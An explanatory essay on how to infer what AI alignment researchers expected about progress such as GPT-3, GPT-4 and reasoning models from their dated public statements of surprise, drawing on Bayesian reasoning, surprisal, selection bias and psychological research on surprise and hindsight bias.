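# Inferring what alignment researchers expected from their dated public reactions of surprise

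## What a dated reaction can show about an earlier expectation

In early September 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend), took questions in an online chat. In the transcript, *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, he calls it "very unpleasantly surprising" how little architectural complexity a system needs to start generalizing, and how fast such systems scale with more computing power. He did not say how complex he had expected such a system to be, or how sure he had been, so a reader has to infer both from his surprise.

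It is hard to establish what alignment researchers expected before the present generation of AI systems, because the field developed through essays and long debates between blogs, and its members seldom gave a probability and a date for an outcome that anyone could later check. From 2020 on, a series of language models (programs that produce text by predicting how it continues) did things that many researchers had not expected soon, and quite a few of them admitted this in dated public statements. If such statements reliably reveal earlier expectations, they can replace some of the missing forecasts and help show which ways of thinking about AI anticipated the last few years. If they don't, much of the argument over who "got it right" has little evidence behind it.

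### Why anyone reasons backwards from surprise

Better evidence than dated reactions is scarce. In 2023, the AI blog Planned Obsolescence wrote that "ML [machine learning] researchers rarely register predictions." Its writers looked for advance predictions of how models would do on MATH, a set of problems from high-school mathematics contests, and found none from ML researchers except those of Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning. Surveys and forecasting contests provide some, but they mostly cover ML researchers in general and practised forecasters, and much less the small group that works on alignment.

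Earlier expectations can also be found in old texts, but the work is slow. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* searches some 700 pages of debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, from 2008 to 2013, for claims that later events could support or contradict. It describes the search for clear predictions as painful and warns that the positions people now remember from the debate differ somewhat from the ones the two men took.

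So people turn to reactions, relying on an idea that Yudkowsky himself had spelt out long before. In *Think Like Reality*, Yudkowsky (2007) argued that surprise "exists in the map, not in the territory", meaning that a fact surprises only someone whose model of the world gave it a low probability. A report of surprise is therefore rough evidence of what that person's model predicted. He concluded that one should discard a model that *consistently* gives tiny probabilities to what happens, so a single surprise is not enough reason to discard one.

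Stuart Armstrong objected in a comment on Yudkowsky's post that people can develop very good intuition about things that still strike them as strange. A physicist may find quantum mechanics, the post's own example, bizarre for a whole career and still assign the right probability to every measurement. Someone may therefore call a result "surprising" because it feels strange, even if they hadn't given it a low probability. The objection probably applies less to the release of a new AI model, which most people encounter once, without years of practice at predicting it. Still, someone who had fully expected large language models to work might find the first fluent conversation uncanny and call it "surprising".

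*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* uses the same premise to reason in the opposite direction, from a view to a reaction. It takes a view from the old texts and asks how surprised someone who held it would have been by what happened, so it doesn't need anyone's actual reaction. Inferring a view from an actual reaction is harder, because several quite different views could have produced the same surprise.

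### Three episodes

Most of the reactions that matter here concern three episodes:

- May 2020, GPT-3: a language model from OpenAI that picked up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, without further training.
- November 2022 and March 2023, ChatGPT and GPT-4: a free chatbot that anyone could talk to, and then a much more capable model, notably at programming and reasoning.
- From September 2024, reasoning models: models that developers train to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, beginning with OpenAI's o1-preview.

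Different systems were new in different ways, and GPT-3 was new in where its abilities came from. In *Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern argued that GPT-3 demonstrated that the problems of simple neural networks vanish when their builders make them very large and train them on very large datasets. The usual belief was that such abilities required complicated architectures and clever algorithms. Yudkowsky was surprised by something similar. A system's architecture is its parts and how they fit together. GPT-3 is mostly one giant network, while AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, combined a search procedure with separate networks for choosing moves and judging positions.

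Surprise at ChatGPT is harder to interpret, because a specialist who professed astonishment in December 2022 may have been reacting to what the model could do or to how many people suddenly wanted to use it. OpenAI (2022) presented ChatGPT as a sibling of InstructGPT, a model already trained to follow instructions, and stressed the dialogue format, which let it answer follow-up questions, admit mistakes and reject some requests. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* mentioned that DeepMind had recently introduced a similar chatbot, Sparrow, which could search the internet. Surprise at GPT-4 is less ambiguous, since the gain in ability was large by any account. Planned Obsolescence gives scores of 44% for GPT-3 and 86.4% for GPT-4 on MMLU, a test of multiple-choice questions from professional and academic subjects.

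### The terms

A *framework* is a connected set of claims, held by a researcher or group, about how advanced AI will develop and why aligning it is hard or easy. Yudkowsky's side of his debate with Hanson is an example. He held that AI would at some point make a fast, local jump in capability, over weeks or hours, which they called "FOOM". He also held that about ten deep insights, perhaps only one or two, separated the AI of the time from superhuman AI, and that algorithms mattered more than computing power. He has also argued that good behaviour trained into a weak system is unlikely to survive once the system becomes far stronger. In Hanson's framework, progress would come from many small improvements that spread easily between projects.

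An *implicit prediction* is an expectation that someone held, or that their framework implied, before an event but that they never wrote down as a forecast. During his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky estimated that a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even 1996, could probably run a mind about as smart as a human's. This estimate was not a forecast of how much computing power AI developers would buy in the following decade. But *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* argues that a person who believed him would have been extremely surprised by the years from 2012 to 2020, when the computing power spent on training runs doubled every six months and the doubling was nearly always key to the better results. A reader has to infer the implicit prediction, which is that leading systems would not need such growth.

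A *contemporaneous reaction* is a public statement about an event, made soon after it, whose date anyone can check. According to Planned Obsolescence, Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, told a US Senate committee in July 2023 that he was one of many people surprised by the "giant leap" made by ChatGPT and similar systems. That was eight months after ChatGPT's release and four after GPT-4's. Yudkowsky's remark is a borderline case, because it came sixteen months after GPT-3 and described a run of results more than any one of them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he works, published the transcript later still, on 11 November, according to MIRI (2021), which describes the text as partially redacted and lightly edited.

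A prompt reaction may still show little about what someone had expected. On 30 November 2022, the day ChatGPT came out, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman posted that science fiction had been right about talking to computers in ordinary language, as The Decoder reported. But he was launching the product, and his post shows almost nothing about what he had thought likely a year earlier.

A *recollected expectation* is a later statement of what one had expected before an event. It often appears alongside a reaction of surprise. In an interview that Planned Obsolescence quotes, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter remembered having felt "it would be hundreds of years before anything even remotely like a human mind", and said the recent progress "completely caught me off guard". The accuracy of the remark about centuries depends on his memory. The remark about being caught off guard describes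 how the progress struck him, so it would still be some evidence of his earlier expectation even if he had the number of centuries wrong.

Recollections can sometimes be checked against the record. In a later discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky recalled arguing to Hanson that humans have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", which he took as a hint that intelligence carries over between domains. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reports that a search of the debate for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" did not find the argument. Yudkowsky could still have made it, since the two men may well have talked elsewhere, but a reader who repeats the claim is relying on Yudkowsky's memory.

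The *object of surprise* is the particular feature of an event that the speaker had not expected, such as its timing, the ability on display, the simplicity of the design or the public's appetite for it. Bengio's phrase "giant leap" is vague about this. The main writer at Planned Obsolescence, who is a grantmaker, was more specific, reporting from private conversations that many researchers had been surprised by GPT-4's programming and reasoning in particular, even after seeing what the free version of ChatGPT could do. This report is much more informative because it rules out the chat format and the fluent prose, which those researchers already knew about, as the abilities they still underestimated.

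An *explicit update* is a stated change in a probability or a date, together with the evidence that caused it. For example, a hypothetical researcher might write that GPT-4 moved her probability of human-level AI by 2040 from 30% to 50%. Statements that almost meet this definition are common. In a passage that prefaces *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares put the odds of artificial general intelligence by 2070 at around 85% and listed recent progress among his reasons. The passage gives no earlier figure, so it shows his estimate at the time but not how much any event had changed it.

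### From the words to the person, and from the person to the framework

Judging a framework by someone's surprised reaction requires two inferences. The first is from the person's words to what they had expected, and the second is from that expectation to what the framework predicted. Writers who cite a surprise against a school of thought tend to make both inferences without separating them, but either can fail while the other holds.

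Inferring an earlier expectation from a statement of surprise assumes that the speaker meant the words, had considered something improbable, and has correctly identified what it was. Yudkowsky's phrase "unpleasantly surprising" calls for some care, because a person who fears advanced AI may use it mainly to express dismay that simple designs suffice. But he named two specific things that surprised him, which people who are merely dismayed do not usually do. He therefore seems to have thought that generalizing systems would need more elaborate designs than they did.

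A researcher's expectation shows what their framework predicted only if it followed from the framework and not from something else they happened to believe. The claim that "a few deep insights will produce superhuman AI" implies nothing about GPT-3 without further premises about what such insights look like once somebody has built them. Such a premise is an *auxiliary assumption*, a belief that is needed to draw a concrete expectation from a framework but is not part of its core. If the expectation fails, the auxiliary assumption may be at fault, and the researcher can drop it and keep the rest.

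Yudkowsky's sentence expresses two surprises, one on each side of this line. The simplicity of the designs is one of them. We can probably infer his expectation from his words, but the debate texts do little to connect that expectation with his framework. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* considers whether he had made a claim about how well simple architectures would generalize and lists it as "probably not made", because a machine based on a few insights need not be simple. A few insights are enough to steer a rocket, but rockets are still complicated. His surprise about architecture is therefore some evidence of what he expected before 2021, but rather weak evidence about whether the framework was wrong.

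For computing power, the well-documented part is the link to the framework. He wrote in the debate that he expected returns on algorithms to dominate, and he made a point several times of rejecting the view that human-level AI would have to wait for computers to match the brain. This belief also supported the framework, because an AI that needs little hardware can leap ahead in a basement without first buying or stealing machines. If his words in 2021 were loose, and years of watching neural networks grow had ended his surprise at scaling well before GPT-3, then those words would not show what he expected just before GPT-3. But his 2008 expectation would still have come from the framework, and the growth in computing power would still count against it.

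Temperament and habit also make it harder to draw conclusions about a framework from one person's surprise. In the same preface, Soares describes trying to adjust his beliefs until progress in AI surprised him upwards about as often as downwards. Someone who managed this would keep being surprised. Each surprise would show that a particular guess was wrong, but only a long run of surprises in one direction would suggest a problem with the framework behind the guesses.

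The two inferences also require different evidence. Working out what a person meant by "surprising" requires their other statements from around the same date and knowledge of how people report surprise and remember their own forecasts. The most useful evidence that a framework had implied the opposite of what happened is a text from before the event in which people who held the framework said that it implied this.

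## How to infer a probability from a statement of surprise

Suppose a researcher writes that a new model surprised her, and a reader wants to infer how likely she had thought such a model was. Bayes' rule is the standard formula for calculating how much her statement should change his view. To use it, he has to estimate how probable her statement would be if she had thought the model unlikely, and how probable it would be if she had thought it likely.

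### One statement and two hypotheses

Under the *low hypothesis*, the researcher gave the event a probability of 10% or less. Under the *high hypothesis*, she gave it 50% or more. (The example ignores the range between 10% and 50%, where plenty of real people will have been.) If S stands for a public statement of surprise, Bayes' rule in its odds form is:

P(low | S) / P(high | S) = [P(low) / P(high)] × [P(S | low) / P(S | high)]

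The prior odds, P(low) / P(high), express what the reader believed before seeing the statement. The likelihood ratio, P(S | low) / P(S | high), is how many times more probable the statement is under the low hypothesis than under the high one.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the reader starts with even odds that a researcher thought an event unlikely rather than likely. If she thought it unlikely, she has only a 50% chance of saying in public that it surprised her, since many surprised people are busy or would rather not admit it. If she thought it likely, she has a 10% chance of saying the same, perhaps out of politeness or because the result felt strange. A public statement of surprise therefore has a likelihood ratio of 5, which moves the odds from 1:1 to 5:1 and raises the probability that she thought the event unlikely from 50% to 83%.

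If she says nothing, the odds become 5:9, because silence has a 50% chance under the low hypothesis and a 90% chance under the other. The probability of the low hypothesis falls from 50% to 36%. Silence is weaker evidence than a statement because people who were surprised often keep quiet too, and it is probably even weaker than in this example. If only 5% of surprised researchers and 1% of unsurprised ones said in public that they were surprised, a statement would still be five times as probable under the low hypothesis and would raise it from 50% to 83%, while silence would lower it to 49%.

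Silence is stronger evidence when it comes from someone who comments readily. A blogger who writes at length about every major release might have a 90% chance of expressing surprise if they had given the result a low probability, and a 10% chance if they had given it a high one. If those two hypotheses started out equally likely, the blogger's silence would reduce the probability of the first to 10%. Silence from a researcher who posts twice a year is almost no evidence either way.

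The 83% is fragile too. If people who had expected the event still called it surprising 30% of the time, the same statement would raise the low hypothesis to only about 63%. Hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate afterwards how expected an outcome was, would probably make genuinely surprised people less likely to say so. The prior odds matter as well. A reader whose study of the researcher's earlier essays had made the high hypothesis four times as probable as the low one would end at 56%, barely better than a coin toss. (A researcher who states how much a result changed her probability spares the reader much of this guesswork, because he can calculate a likelihood ratio from the change.)

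### What the word "surprised" leaves open

Surprisal measures how improbable someone considered an event that happened. It is the negative logarithm of the probability they gave the event. With base 2 the unit is the bit, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. An event someone thought 25% likely has a surprisal of 2 bits, and one they thought 1% likely has about 6.6 bits. Two researchers who gave the same event these two probabilities could both honestly write "I was surprised", even though one thought it 25 times as likely as the other did.

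It is hard to say how improbable an event must be to surprise someone. Morton (2014) remarks in *Surprise* that people raise their eyebrows when a coin lands heads for the fourth time in a row, which has a probability of one in sixteen (4 bits). Baras and Na'aman, in *What Makes Something Surprising?*, think some surprise is appropriate even at 50% (1 bit). Their example is someone who buys half the tickets in a high-stakes lottery and wins, but could just as easily have lost a great deal of money. If they are right, the word "surprised" alone doesn't exclude even the high hypothesis.

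The word also has a use that involves no emotion. In another of their examples, a colleague mentions that she was surprised to find no traffic on the way to work. She means only that she had expected traffic. This unemotional use is better evidence of what someone expected than an exclamation is.

The researcher may also have had no probability in mind. Baras and Na'aman say they expected not to meet a pink elephant on their usual path through a botanical garden, even though the idea had never occurred to them. If asked beforehand whether they would meet one, they would have said no at once. It is less clear what a researcher in 2019 would have said if asked whether a language model would learn new tasks from a few examples in its prompt. Some would have had an answer ready, and others would have made up a number on the spot. For the second group, the inferred probability describes an answer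 they would have given rather than a belief they already held.

### Why improbable events often surprise nobody

Ten tosses of a fair coin can produce 1,024 different sequences, each with a surprisal of 10 bits, yet almost none of them surprise people. *Why Do Certain States Of Affairs Call Out For Explanation?* (Baras, 2018) presents the same puzzle with dice. One die, rolled ten times, lands 1642346124, and another lands 5555555555. If the dice are fair, each sequence had a probability of about one in 60 million, but only the fives make people suspicious.

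The philosopher Paul Horwich proposed in *Probability and Evidence* (1982), which Baras quotes, that an event is surprising only if it undermines the assumptions that made it look improbable. Ten fives cast doubt on the assumption that the die is fair, because a rival hypothesis, that the die is loaded, would make ten fives quite likely. The jumbled sequence has no such rival. Baras gives an example in which the rival has a prior probability of 1%, the event is 90% likely if the rival is true, and the event's overall probability is 1%. The rival's probability then rises to 0.9 × 0.01 / 0.01, or 90%.

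On this account, a researcher's surprise would be the kind of evidence that someone judging a framework looks for. Surprise at GPT-3 might undermine the assumption that such abilities need elaborate designs, and support the rival view that size and data are enough. A reader should therefore look for the assumption that the event called into question, as well as the strength of the adjective.

But Horwich's account doesn't fit everything people call surprising. Harker (2012), in *A Surprise for Horwich*, argues that it misses important features of surprises. The philosopher Schlesinger had made the same objection, and Baras retells it with an example. Someone tests the die thoroughly, finds it fair, and then rolls ten fives. No rival hypothesis is left, yet most people would be more astonished than if the die were untested. Baras grants this, but he separates the feeling of surprise from a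 reason to think that something needs explaining. Someone who knows the die is fair should attribute the fives to chance, however amazing they feel.

His example of the reverse case, which matters more for AI, is a coin that has landed heads a thousand times. Another head surprises nobody, though the run still needs an explanation. Similarly, a researcher who had watched language models improve for three years might not have been surprised by GPT-4, even if her framework didn't explain why they kept improving. We could infer from her lack of surprise that she had got used to the trend, but not that her framework had predicted it.

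Baras objects to the accounts that later philosophers built on Horwich. One objection is that they get the order wrong. We doubt the die because the fives seem to need an explanation, so the doubt can't be what makes them need one. Another is that rival explanations are too easy to invent. A magician who is fond of 1642346124 would explain the jumbled sequence perfectly. If we admit only rivals that were reasonably probable beforehand, ordinary Bayesian reasoning is enough, and the special notion of a striking event adds nothing. This is a problem for philosophers who want the notion to support an argument of its own, but much less so for a reader of researchers' reactions, who only wants to know which belief became weaker.

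Baras and Na'aman take a broader view, on which an event is surprising to a person if it is both unexpected and significant to them. Their main example is a couple from Tennessee who won a lottery at odds of 292 million to one, or about 28 bits of surprisal. A stranger has no reason to be surprised, since somebody had to win, but the couple's friends do. Everyone else would too if the winners had promised the money to the search for a vaccine and the search had then succeeded, or if Nostradamus had predicted the win. A pattern in the details might also be enough, such as a win of $533 million on a 53rd anniversary with the 533rd ticket the couple had ever bought.

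This weakens the inference for alignment researchers. Many of them believe that lives depend on how fast AI advances, so a leap in capability matters to them whatever probability they gave it. They may well call it surprising even if they had thought it as likely as not. If that raises the chance of a statement under the high hypothesis from 10% to 25%, the statement raises the probability of the low hypothesis to 67% instead of 83%. It also makes groups hard to compare, since alignment researchers might say they are surprised more often than engineers simply because they care more about the result. Nobody comments on details they don't care about, such as the exact number of parameters in GPT-3, however improbable those details were.

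People can also be surprised by things they had good reason to expect. Baras and Na'aman describe someone who comes home on his birthday, sees his friends' bicycles outside, doesn't realize they are there for a party, and is startled when he finds one. They also note that mathematical results surprise people, although standard probability theory assigns every mathematical truth a probability of 1. Similarly, a researcher's framework can imply a result that she never worked out. Her surprise at that result is good evidence of what she expected but is not evidence against the framework, which is another reason to distinguish her expectations from what her framework implies.

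### What a run of surprises adds

Even a perfect forecaster sees one-in-ten events happen one time in ten, so a single surprise says little about whether her expectations were sound. A series of them can say more, because of a rule that Yudkowsky (2007), in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, derives from elementary probability. Let H be a hypothesis and E a piece of evidence that may or may not turn up. Then:

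P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

Today's probability is the average of the probabilities one might hold tomorrow, each weighted by its chance, so the expected change is zero. For the invented researcher above, with even prior odds, there is a 30% chance that she professes surprise, which would raise the probability of the low hypothesis by 33 points, and a 70% chance that she stays silent, which would lower it by 14 points. Weighted by their chances, the rise and the fall are each about 10 points, so they cancel.

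Anyone who counts a researcher's surprise as evidence against her framework must therefore count her lack of surprise as at least slight evidence for it. Yudkowsky takes an example of breaking this rule from Friedrich Spee von Langenfeld, a priest who heard the confessions of people condemned as witches and wrote about their trials in 1631. A bad life was treated as proof of guilt, and so was a good life, because witches supposedly liked to appear virtuous. A critic makes the same error if he treats a researcher's surprise as proof that her framework failed and her composure as proof that she is misrepresenting what she expected.

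Repeated surprises in the same direction can indicate bias. A researcher might name, before each of six model releases, a test score that she thinks the model is as likely to exceed as to miss. If the first model beats her figure, that had a 50% chance of happening and shows nothing. If all six do, the chance was one in 64, and her estimates were almost certainly too low. This holds even if all six models improved for the same reason, such as more computing power, because after two or three misses she should have raised her figures until the next model was again as likely to fall short as to exceed them.

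The rule concerns the average size of changes, not how often they go each way. Yudkowsky notes that a high chance of weak evidence in one direction has to balance a low chance of strong evidence in the other. Someone who is 95% sure that the next model will beat the last one should expect small confirmations nearly every time, so a long string of them is not a sign of bias. A handful of real surprises doesn't show bias either, without a count of the occasions on which they could have occurred. A researcher who gives each of fifty developments a 10% chance should see about five of them happen, so five surprises would be good calibration. Five surprises would be very poor calibration if the researcher had made only six such predictions.

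Soares tried to be surprised upwards about as often as downwards, as a check for this sort of bias. He mentioned this in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Soares 2021), in a list of reasons for expecting artificial general intelligence (AGI) within about fifty years. After making the adjustment, he wrote, "I ended up expecting a bunch of progress." Joe Carlsmith, the analyst at the funder Open Philanthropy to whom he addressed the list, replied that he was "broadly sympathetic". Soares's rule balances the number of surprises but not their size, so it suits estimates like the six test scores better than long shots.

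If balancing his surprises led him to expect more progress, then before the exercise progress had probably exceeded his expectations more often than it fell short. This is evidence that his earlier expectation was too low, though he doesn't say when he held it, how far off it was or which results exposed it.

In the same exchange, both men also said in advance what would not shock them, which is better evidence of what they expected than a later reaction. Soares wrote that he wouldn't be all that shocked to learn that some group had reached the brink of AGI, and that the news might come in two years, or ten, or twenty. Carlsmith said much the same about five years, mainly for the case in which scaling up systems like GPT-3 works, but thought two years was "pushing it". Neither remark includes a probability, but if either man had later claimed to be astonished by rapid progress, a reader could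 have cited these remarks as evidence against the claim.

Carlsmith also tested Soares's reasoning for the fault that Spee had described. Soares had argued that AGI looked closer because AI had overcome barriers such as image recognition and Go. Carlsmith asked whether Soares would have said, before AI overcame these barriers, that it had to do so before reaching AGI. According to a summary of his reply, Soares had considered AI's inability to make practical use of visual information a fairly solid argument that AGI was not imminent. He was therefore prepared to count the evidence both ways, although he said this after AI had made the progress in question.

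### Choosing the people before the quotations

Collecting reactions by searching for the word "surprised" biases the sample. Suppose that 50 of 100 researchers had thought an event unlikely and the other 50 had thought it likely. At the invented rates of 50% and 10%, 25 of the first group and five of the second say that they were surprised. The search finds only those 30, so a reader concludes that the field didn't expect the event, even though half of the researchers had thought it likely.

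Reading the thirty quotations more carefully can't correct this impression, because they don't show how many researchers they were drawn from. They could come from 60 researchers who had all thought the event unlikely, or from 300 who had all thought it likely. Spee could see what was wrong with the witch trials because he heard many confessions, whereas anyone following a single case, as Yudkowsky points out, would have heard only one branch of the argument.

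A keyword search also distorts the direction of surprise. Progress that exceeds expectations usually comes with a launch that people react to, but no such event prompts them to comment when progress falls short. A researcher who had expected a capable household robot by 2021 may never have mentioned that it hadn't arrived, or may have written "disappointing" or "still can't", which a search for words of surprise may miss. A collection of dated surprises will therefore contain disproportionately many upward ones even if people's expectations were well balanced, which invalidates the test for a one-sided run.

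An analyst should fix a list of people before looking for reactions, then search for every one of them in the same places and over the same number of weeks after the event. The list should come from a source older than the event, such as a record of people who published alignment papers in the preceding year. A list of people who are prominent today would be biased, since some of them are prominent partly because they turned out to be right. Those who said nothing should stay on the list, marked "no reaction found", with a note of how much they published in those weeks, because silence is stronger evidence when the person was writing daily.

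Once the total is known, the number of people who profess surprise can be used to estimate how many had thought the event unlikely. Let x be their share of the list. If 30 people out of 100 profess surprise, then 0.5x + 0.1(1 − x) = 0.3, and x is one half, which is correct. But alignment is a small field, and a realistic list is shorter. If the list has 40 names and half of them had thought the event unlikely, the expected number of statements of surprise is 12, but 9 or 15 would be unremarkable. Nine would put the share at 31%, and 15 would put it at 69%. A fixed list removes the bias of the search, but an estimate from so few people is still imprecise, and the rates of 0.5 and 0.1 are as uncertain as before.

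### A form for recording a reaction

Recording the same information about each reaction makes them easier to compare. The form below has seven entries and uses Yudkowsky's September 2021 remark about simple architectures and scaling as an example.

| Entry | What to write down | Yudkowsky's remark |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Name, and the framework the person held before the event | Eliezer Yudkowsky; a few deep insights and a fast, local jump in capability |
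| Date | When the person said it, and when it became public if that was later | Early September 2021; public on 11 November 2021 |
| Delay | Time between the event and the statement | Just over fifteen months after GPT-3, though he named no single event |
| Object | The feature that surprised, as narrowly as the words allow | How little architectural complexity generalization needs; how fast such systems scale with computing power |
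| Direction | More or sooner than expected, or less or later | More than expected, on both counts |
| Strength | The exact words, and any probability the person gave | "Very unpleasantly surprising"; no probability |
| Earlier statements | What the person had said on the same point before the event | On computing power, that returns on algorithms would dominate; on simple architectures, probably no claim in the debate with Hanson |

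The entry for strength should keep the speaker's own words, because some people use strong words more freely than others. "Somewhat surprised" from a cautious writer may indicate more bits of surprise than "stunned" from an excitable one, and the only way to find out is to compare the phrase with how the same person describes other surprises. A remark that expresses surprise at two things, like Yudkowsky's, needs two rows in any later count, because the evidence behind each differs so much.

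Whoever records the earlier statements should do so before reading the reaction, or leave it to a colleague who hasn't seen it. Old essays on AI are long and often vague, so someone who already knows that the author was surprised in 2020 can easily find a paragraph from 2015 that seems to explain why.

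## What experiments show about surprise and remembered expectations

The Bayesian example assumed that researchers who had thought an event unlikely would say they were surprised half the time, and that those who had thought it likely would say so a tenth of the time. Nobody seems to have measured these rates among AI researchers. Psychologists have tested two assumptions behind them, and both are only partly true. The first is that people are more surprised by an event the less probable they thought it was. The second is that people can still recall what they expected once they know the result.

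### What makes an outcome surprising

People's surprise at an outcome follows its probability most closely when they have just stated how likely they think it is. In a 2000 study, Reisenzein asked participants multiple-choice questions and had them rate their confidence in each answer. When they learned the correct answers, their surprise closely matched the confidence they had stated. Maguire, Maguire and Keane (2011), in *Making Sense of Surprise*, cite this result in support of the intuitive view that surprise depends on probability, then describe other results that don't fit it.

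In an experiment that Teigen and Keren published in 2003, people read about Erik, a runner in a 5,000-metre race with two laps to go. One group read that all the runners were bunched together. Another read that Erik was second, behind a single leader and far ahead of everyone else. The second group gave him a better chance of winning (37.4% on average, against 14.1%) but rated a win as slightly more surprising (4.16 against 3.96 on a five-point scale). The second group's estimate corresponds to 1.4 bits of surprisal and the first group's to 2.8 bits, so the group with the lower surprisal gave the higher surprise rating.

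Teigen and Keren concluded that surprise depends on the contrast between what happened and what people expected instead. In the bunched race nobody was the favourite, so Erik's win didn't contradict any particular expectation. The two ratings are close, and people were only imagining the race, so the experiment doesn't show that improbability is irrelevant. But it does suggest that two researchers who both gave a result 10% could react quite differently. One might have been confident that only elaborate architectures would produce a certain ability, while the other spread her expectations over a dozen approaches. If a simple network then produced it, the first would probably be more surprised. His surprise would be evidence that he had been confident in the alternative, which is often the part of a forecast that comes from the researcher's framework.

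Rebecca Maguire and her co-authors found a larger gap between surprise and probability. They asked 84 students at Maynooth, in Ireland, how probable rain was the next day and how much it would surprise them. One description of the weather said that it rains one day a week, and another that an approaching area of high pressure would bring clear, sunny conditions. The students thought rain about equally improbable in both cases, at 15% and 16%. But their average surprise was 2.6 out of 7 for the first description and 5.2 for the second. (These figures leave out 23 students who had put the chance of rain above 20% even though it rained one day in seven. If so many undergraduates stumble over that question, we shouldn't expect much precision from anyone's probability for a new kind of AI system.)

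According to Maguire and colleagues, surprise depends on how hard it is to fit an event into one's existing picture of the situation. On this account, a researcher who believed only that AI produces some breakthrough every few years could take almost any breakthrough calmly. Her belief is a reference-class prediction, a forecast that something of a broad kind will happen, without specifying which instance. Someone with a detailed theory of why language models could not do arithmetic would be startled when one did. The calmer researcher's prediction was not necessarily better, and may only have been vaguer.

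The contrast account did poorly in a further experiment from the same paper, in which separate groups judged how surprising and how probable the outcomes of short stories were. The probability of an outcome correlated with surprise at −0.52, explaining about a quarter of the variation. The contrast between the outcome and the most likely alternative correlated with surprise at only 0.30, which was not statistically significant. Foster and Keane (2015) point out in *Why Some Surprises are More Surprising than Others* that even the first correlation may overstate the support for the probability account, because people estimated the probabilities after reading what happened.

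### Surprise without an earlier expectation

Kahneman and Miller (1986), in *Norm Theory*, questioned whether surprise requires an expectation. They proposed that an event brings to mind its own alternatives, some remembered and some constructed on the spot, and that the event seems abnormal if those alternatives come to mind easily. Suppose an observer knows that Marty loved his aunt and tends to show his emotions. She may be surprised when he doesn't cry at the funeral, even though he rarely cries and nobody else there is crying. She need not have predicted that he would cry. Once she sees that he isn't crying, she can easily imagine him doing so, and the contrast surprises her.

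The process can also make an event seem normal afterwards. In another of their examples, a guest in a restaurant tastes the soup and winces. If a second guest then tastes soup from the same tureen and stifles a cry, an onlooker isn't surprised, because the cry reminds him of the wince. He may never have expected the second guest to react. Kahneman and Miller accept that people have expectations and compare an event to any specific one they hold, among other things, but they claim that surprise doesn't require a specific expectation.

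Foster and Keane developed a related idea, that people judge how surprising an event is by how much mental work it takes to explain it. They tested it in eight experiments. In the first, 40 students at University College Dublin read 16 short stories and rated how surprising the endings were from 1 to 7. Some endings had familiar explanations, such as a shopper finding that she has lost her wallet, while others did not, such as a man storming into his boss's office to resign and then hugging him. Endings with familiar explanations averaged 3.74, and the others averaged 5.19.

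This result is less decisive than it looks, because Foster and Keane had five people sort the stories by whether the ending fell "within the range of reasonable outcomes", which is close to asking whether it was probable. The second experiment, with another 40 students, changed the stories. Half of the students read a sentence that partly explained the ending, for example that the shopper's handbag was open, and the others read an irrelevant sentence of the same length. The partial explanation reduced average surprise from 4.41 to 2.90. Foster and Keane concede that a probability theory can account for this too, since an open handbag makes a lost wallet more likely. They think such theories are less able to explain why students took about a second longer to rate the unfamiliar endings and came up with slightly fewer explanations for them.

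Some psychologists do not accept that explanation is central to surprise. *The cognitive-evolutionary model of surprise* reviews the evidence for a rival theory, in which people feel surprise when they become directly aware that an event conflicts with a schema, their organized beliefs about how such things normally go. The review finds indirect support for this theory. The theory ties surprise more closely to what someone believed beforehand, but a schema need not contain a probability, or even a conscious thought about the event.

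A person can also learn from someone else that an event is surprising. Foster and Keane repeat an example from the education researcher Adler, in which two friends watch a game of American football. A player punts the ball at a moment when teams seldom do, and the friend who knows little about the game is surprised only after the other explains how odd it was. A researcher who works outside language modelling might likewise be astonished by a result only after reading a colleague's explanation of why it should have been impossible. Her post would be correctly dated and sincere, but the expectation behind it would be her colleague's.

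The Bayesian example therefore needs a third hypothesis, that the researcher had never considered the event. Suppose a reader considers the three hypotheses equally likely, and that the researcher would profess surprise 40% of the time if she had never considered the event. This rate is invented, like the other two, which are still 50% if she had thought the event improbable and 10% if she had expected it. If she says she was surprised, there is then a 50% chance that she had thought the event improbable, a 40% chance that she had never considered it, and a 10% chance that she had expected it. So if people with no expectation are often surprised, a statement of surprise is good evidence that someone had not expected the event, but much weaker evidence that she had expected it not to happen.

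A critic of a framework needs to know whether it didn't cover the possibility of language models learning from examples, which would make it incomplete, or ruled that possibility out, which would make it wrong.

### Remembering expectations after the result

Hindsight bias affects what people say they expected, even when they did have an expectation. Baruch Fischhoff began studying it experimentally in the 1970s, and *Hindsight bias*, an article on the forum GreaterWrong, describes one of the early experiments. Students read an account of an 1814 conflict between the British and the Gurkhas, which could have ended in a British victory, a Gurkha victory, or a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. The experimenters told each of four groups that a different outcome had happened, and told a fifth group nothing about the outcome. All the students then said what probability they would have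 given each outcome in advance. Typically, people who know of an outcome give it a higher probability than people who don't.

None of these students had made an earlier estimate that they could remember, so they had to reconstruct what they would have thought. A researcher who is asked in 2023 what she expected in 2019 does the same if she never wrote down a forecast.

Paul Slovic and Fischhoff applied the idea to scientific results in 1977. People who knew how the first trial of an experiment had turned out thought later trials were more likely to repeat that result than people who had only considered it as one possibility. A finding looked less surprising once somebody had reported it. An AI researcher reading about a new model's test scores is in roughly the same position as the people who knew the first result.

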